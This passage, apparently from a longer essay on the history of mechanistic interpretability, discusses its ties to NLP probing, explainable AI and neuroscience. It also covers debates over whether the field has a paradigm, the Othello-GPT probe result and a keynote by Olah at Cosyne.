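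The newcomers often had no training in language processing, or even in machine learning. Many came because they worried about the risks of advanced AI. Until mid-2023 they mostly published on blogs and forums, which many language researchers did not read. Popular guides began their histories in 2021 or 2022. Yonatan Belinkov, an established researcher, complained that a paper had ignored about five years of relevant work, and others joked about the reinvention of probing.

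This account explains the social history far better than Sharkey's does. It also casts doubt on language processing as a source of mechanistic interpretability, because people who had not read the earlier research could hardly have inherited its ideas. Saphra and Wiegreffe's evidence of reinvention also rests mostly on similarities between the earlier and later work. The best case for descent from language processing is the path from word vectors to superposition, where the later researchers named their source.

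Sharkey leaves room for this account, since he accepts that one could also place the field within machine learning.

### Explainable AI

Another commenter asked why Sharkey's history left out explainable AI, the wider effort to explain the decisions of machine-learning systems. The commenter found it questionable that Olah had introduced a new name to separate his work from methods with known weaknesses, given that mechanistic methods later failed in the same ways. The commenter thought the failures of SAEs were unsurprising to anyone who had read more widely.

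One case supports the complaint. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones and found that some popular saliency methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps could not have been explaining what the networks had learned. In 2025 Heap and colleagues used almost the same idea to test SAEs on a transformer with random weights, and SAE developers could have tried it from the start.

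Some did, including Bricken and colleagues with their shuffled weights. Researchers can also ignore a field's warning and still draw on its ideas. Gradient-based methods, like those behind saliency maps, have since returned to mechanistic interpretability as a quick way to estimate which connections matter. The objection is stronger as a criticism of how the community reads than as an account of where its ideas came from.

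### Pre-paradigmatic, or a poor paradigm?

Adam Shai suspected that people who call the field pre-paradigmatic only mean that it currently has no good paradigm. He asked Sharkey what difference the distinction should make to an ordinary researcher. Sharkey replied that it probably made little difference, and that the comparison was mostly useful for relating the field's ideas to those of its neighbours.

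Two others in the discussion still wanted a term for a field without a remotely satisfactory paradigm. One suggested the phrase "lacks good paradigms" for mechanistic interpretability. The other thought a single adjective would help people recognise such fields as a group and adjust how they did research in them.

In a field with a paradigm, even a bad one, researchers should agree on some puzzles and on what would solve them. For example, researchers agreed that shrinkage in SAEs was a problem, and several groups soon proposed fixes that could be compared on the same measures.

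A better example comes from a transformer trained to predict legal moves in Othello. Nonlinear probes could read the state of the board from its activations, but linear ones could not, which seemed to contradict the linear representation hypothesis. Olah suggested that the model might be using features other than the ones the researchers had looked for. Neel Nanda then found that it represented each piece as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white. A linear probe could read this, and changing the activations along the probe's directions made the model predict moves that were legal on the altered board.

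The original probes had failed because whether a piece is black depends on two facts together:

| Player to move | Current player's piece | Opponent's piece |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | White |
| White | White | Black |

This is the "exclusive or" pattern again, so no weighted sum of the two facts gives the colour. Nanda had used the hypothesis to make a definite prediction that could have failed, which is what Kuhn meant by puzzle-solving.

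But researchers have no such agreement about what a feature is, and Barez and colleagues describe the field's scope and standards as still evolving. Researchers seem to share methods and some working assumptions, but not an account of what a finished explanation would look like. Whether that counts as a "paradigm" depends on which of Kuhn's meanings of the word one uses.

### Calls for more borrowing

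Several groups think interpretability researchers have borrowed too little from other fields. In 2024, Martina Vilas and colleagues proposed a framework based on lessons from cognitive neuroscience, where researchers had already struggled to connect measurements of a system's parts with explanations of what it does. Also in 2024, Zhonghao He, Jascha Achterberg and colleagues recommended using different neuroscientific tools for different levels of explanation. Both groups drew on David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. In 2025, Iwan Williams and colleagues argued that the field needs philosophers as ongoing partners to clarify concepts such as representation and examine what its methods can establish.

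Hu and colleagues consider frameworks like that of Vilas's group useful but too general to take a researcher from a particular result to a claim about mechanism, and they offer their own principles to fill that gap. These proposals borrow standards of inference more than concepts or techniques, and the record suggests that interpretability would benefit most from borrowing those standards. Interpretability researchers found polysemantic neurons and population codes without much help, but they repeated several known mistakes when drawing conclusions from these findings.

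Sharkey is less enthusiastic, and now thinks interpretability has largely overtaken computational neuroscience as a source of interesting and relevant ideas. He was also surprised by how few neuroscientists had tried to explain large artificial networks, given how similar the methods are. David Sussillo and Omri Barak were among the exceptions. In 2013 they analysed how the activity of trained recurrent networks moves through activation space, and Sharkey thinks interpretability researchers may have overlooked this work because it was so close to neuroscience. Shai's simpler explanation was that the method applies only to recurrent networks, and most networks used in AI are not recurrent.

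### Ideas going the other way

Some neuroscientists now use the language of mechanistic interpretability for their own problems. *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, 2025) presents it as a single challenge for the study of brains and machines. Neuroscientists can record far more activity than they could a decade ago, but they still lack a theory that explains neural activity in terms people understand and relates it to behaviour. The brain studies that use SAE features have brought a method based on sparse coding back to neuroscience after several years of development on language models.

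Olah appealed directly to neuroscientists in 2026, in a video keynote at Cosyne, the main conference for computational neuroscience. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a blog post by a neuroscientist who attended, describes the talk. Olah said there were two to three years left to influence how AI affects the world. He presented research on how language models represent emotions and asked the audience to help explain such systems. His reasons were that brains and language models both have neurons, and that language models are easier to study, so anyone who can't explain a language model is unlikely to explain a brain.

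The blogger accepted both points but thought Olah had misjudged his audience. A hostile question drew applause, and people mocked the talk in the conference chat. This is one person's impression, and at Olah's request the organisers did not post a recording. The blogger's explanation is plausible. Ten years earlier, someone curious about intelligence in general might well have gone into neuroscience. Many such people have since moved to AI, where there is more money. Those who stayed tend to want to understand animals and brains, and the blogger himself was more interested in the intelligence of worms.
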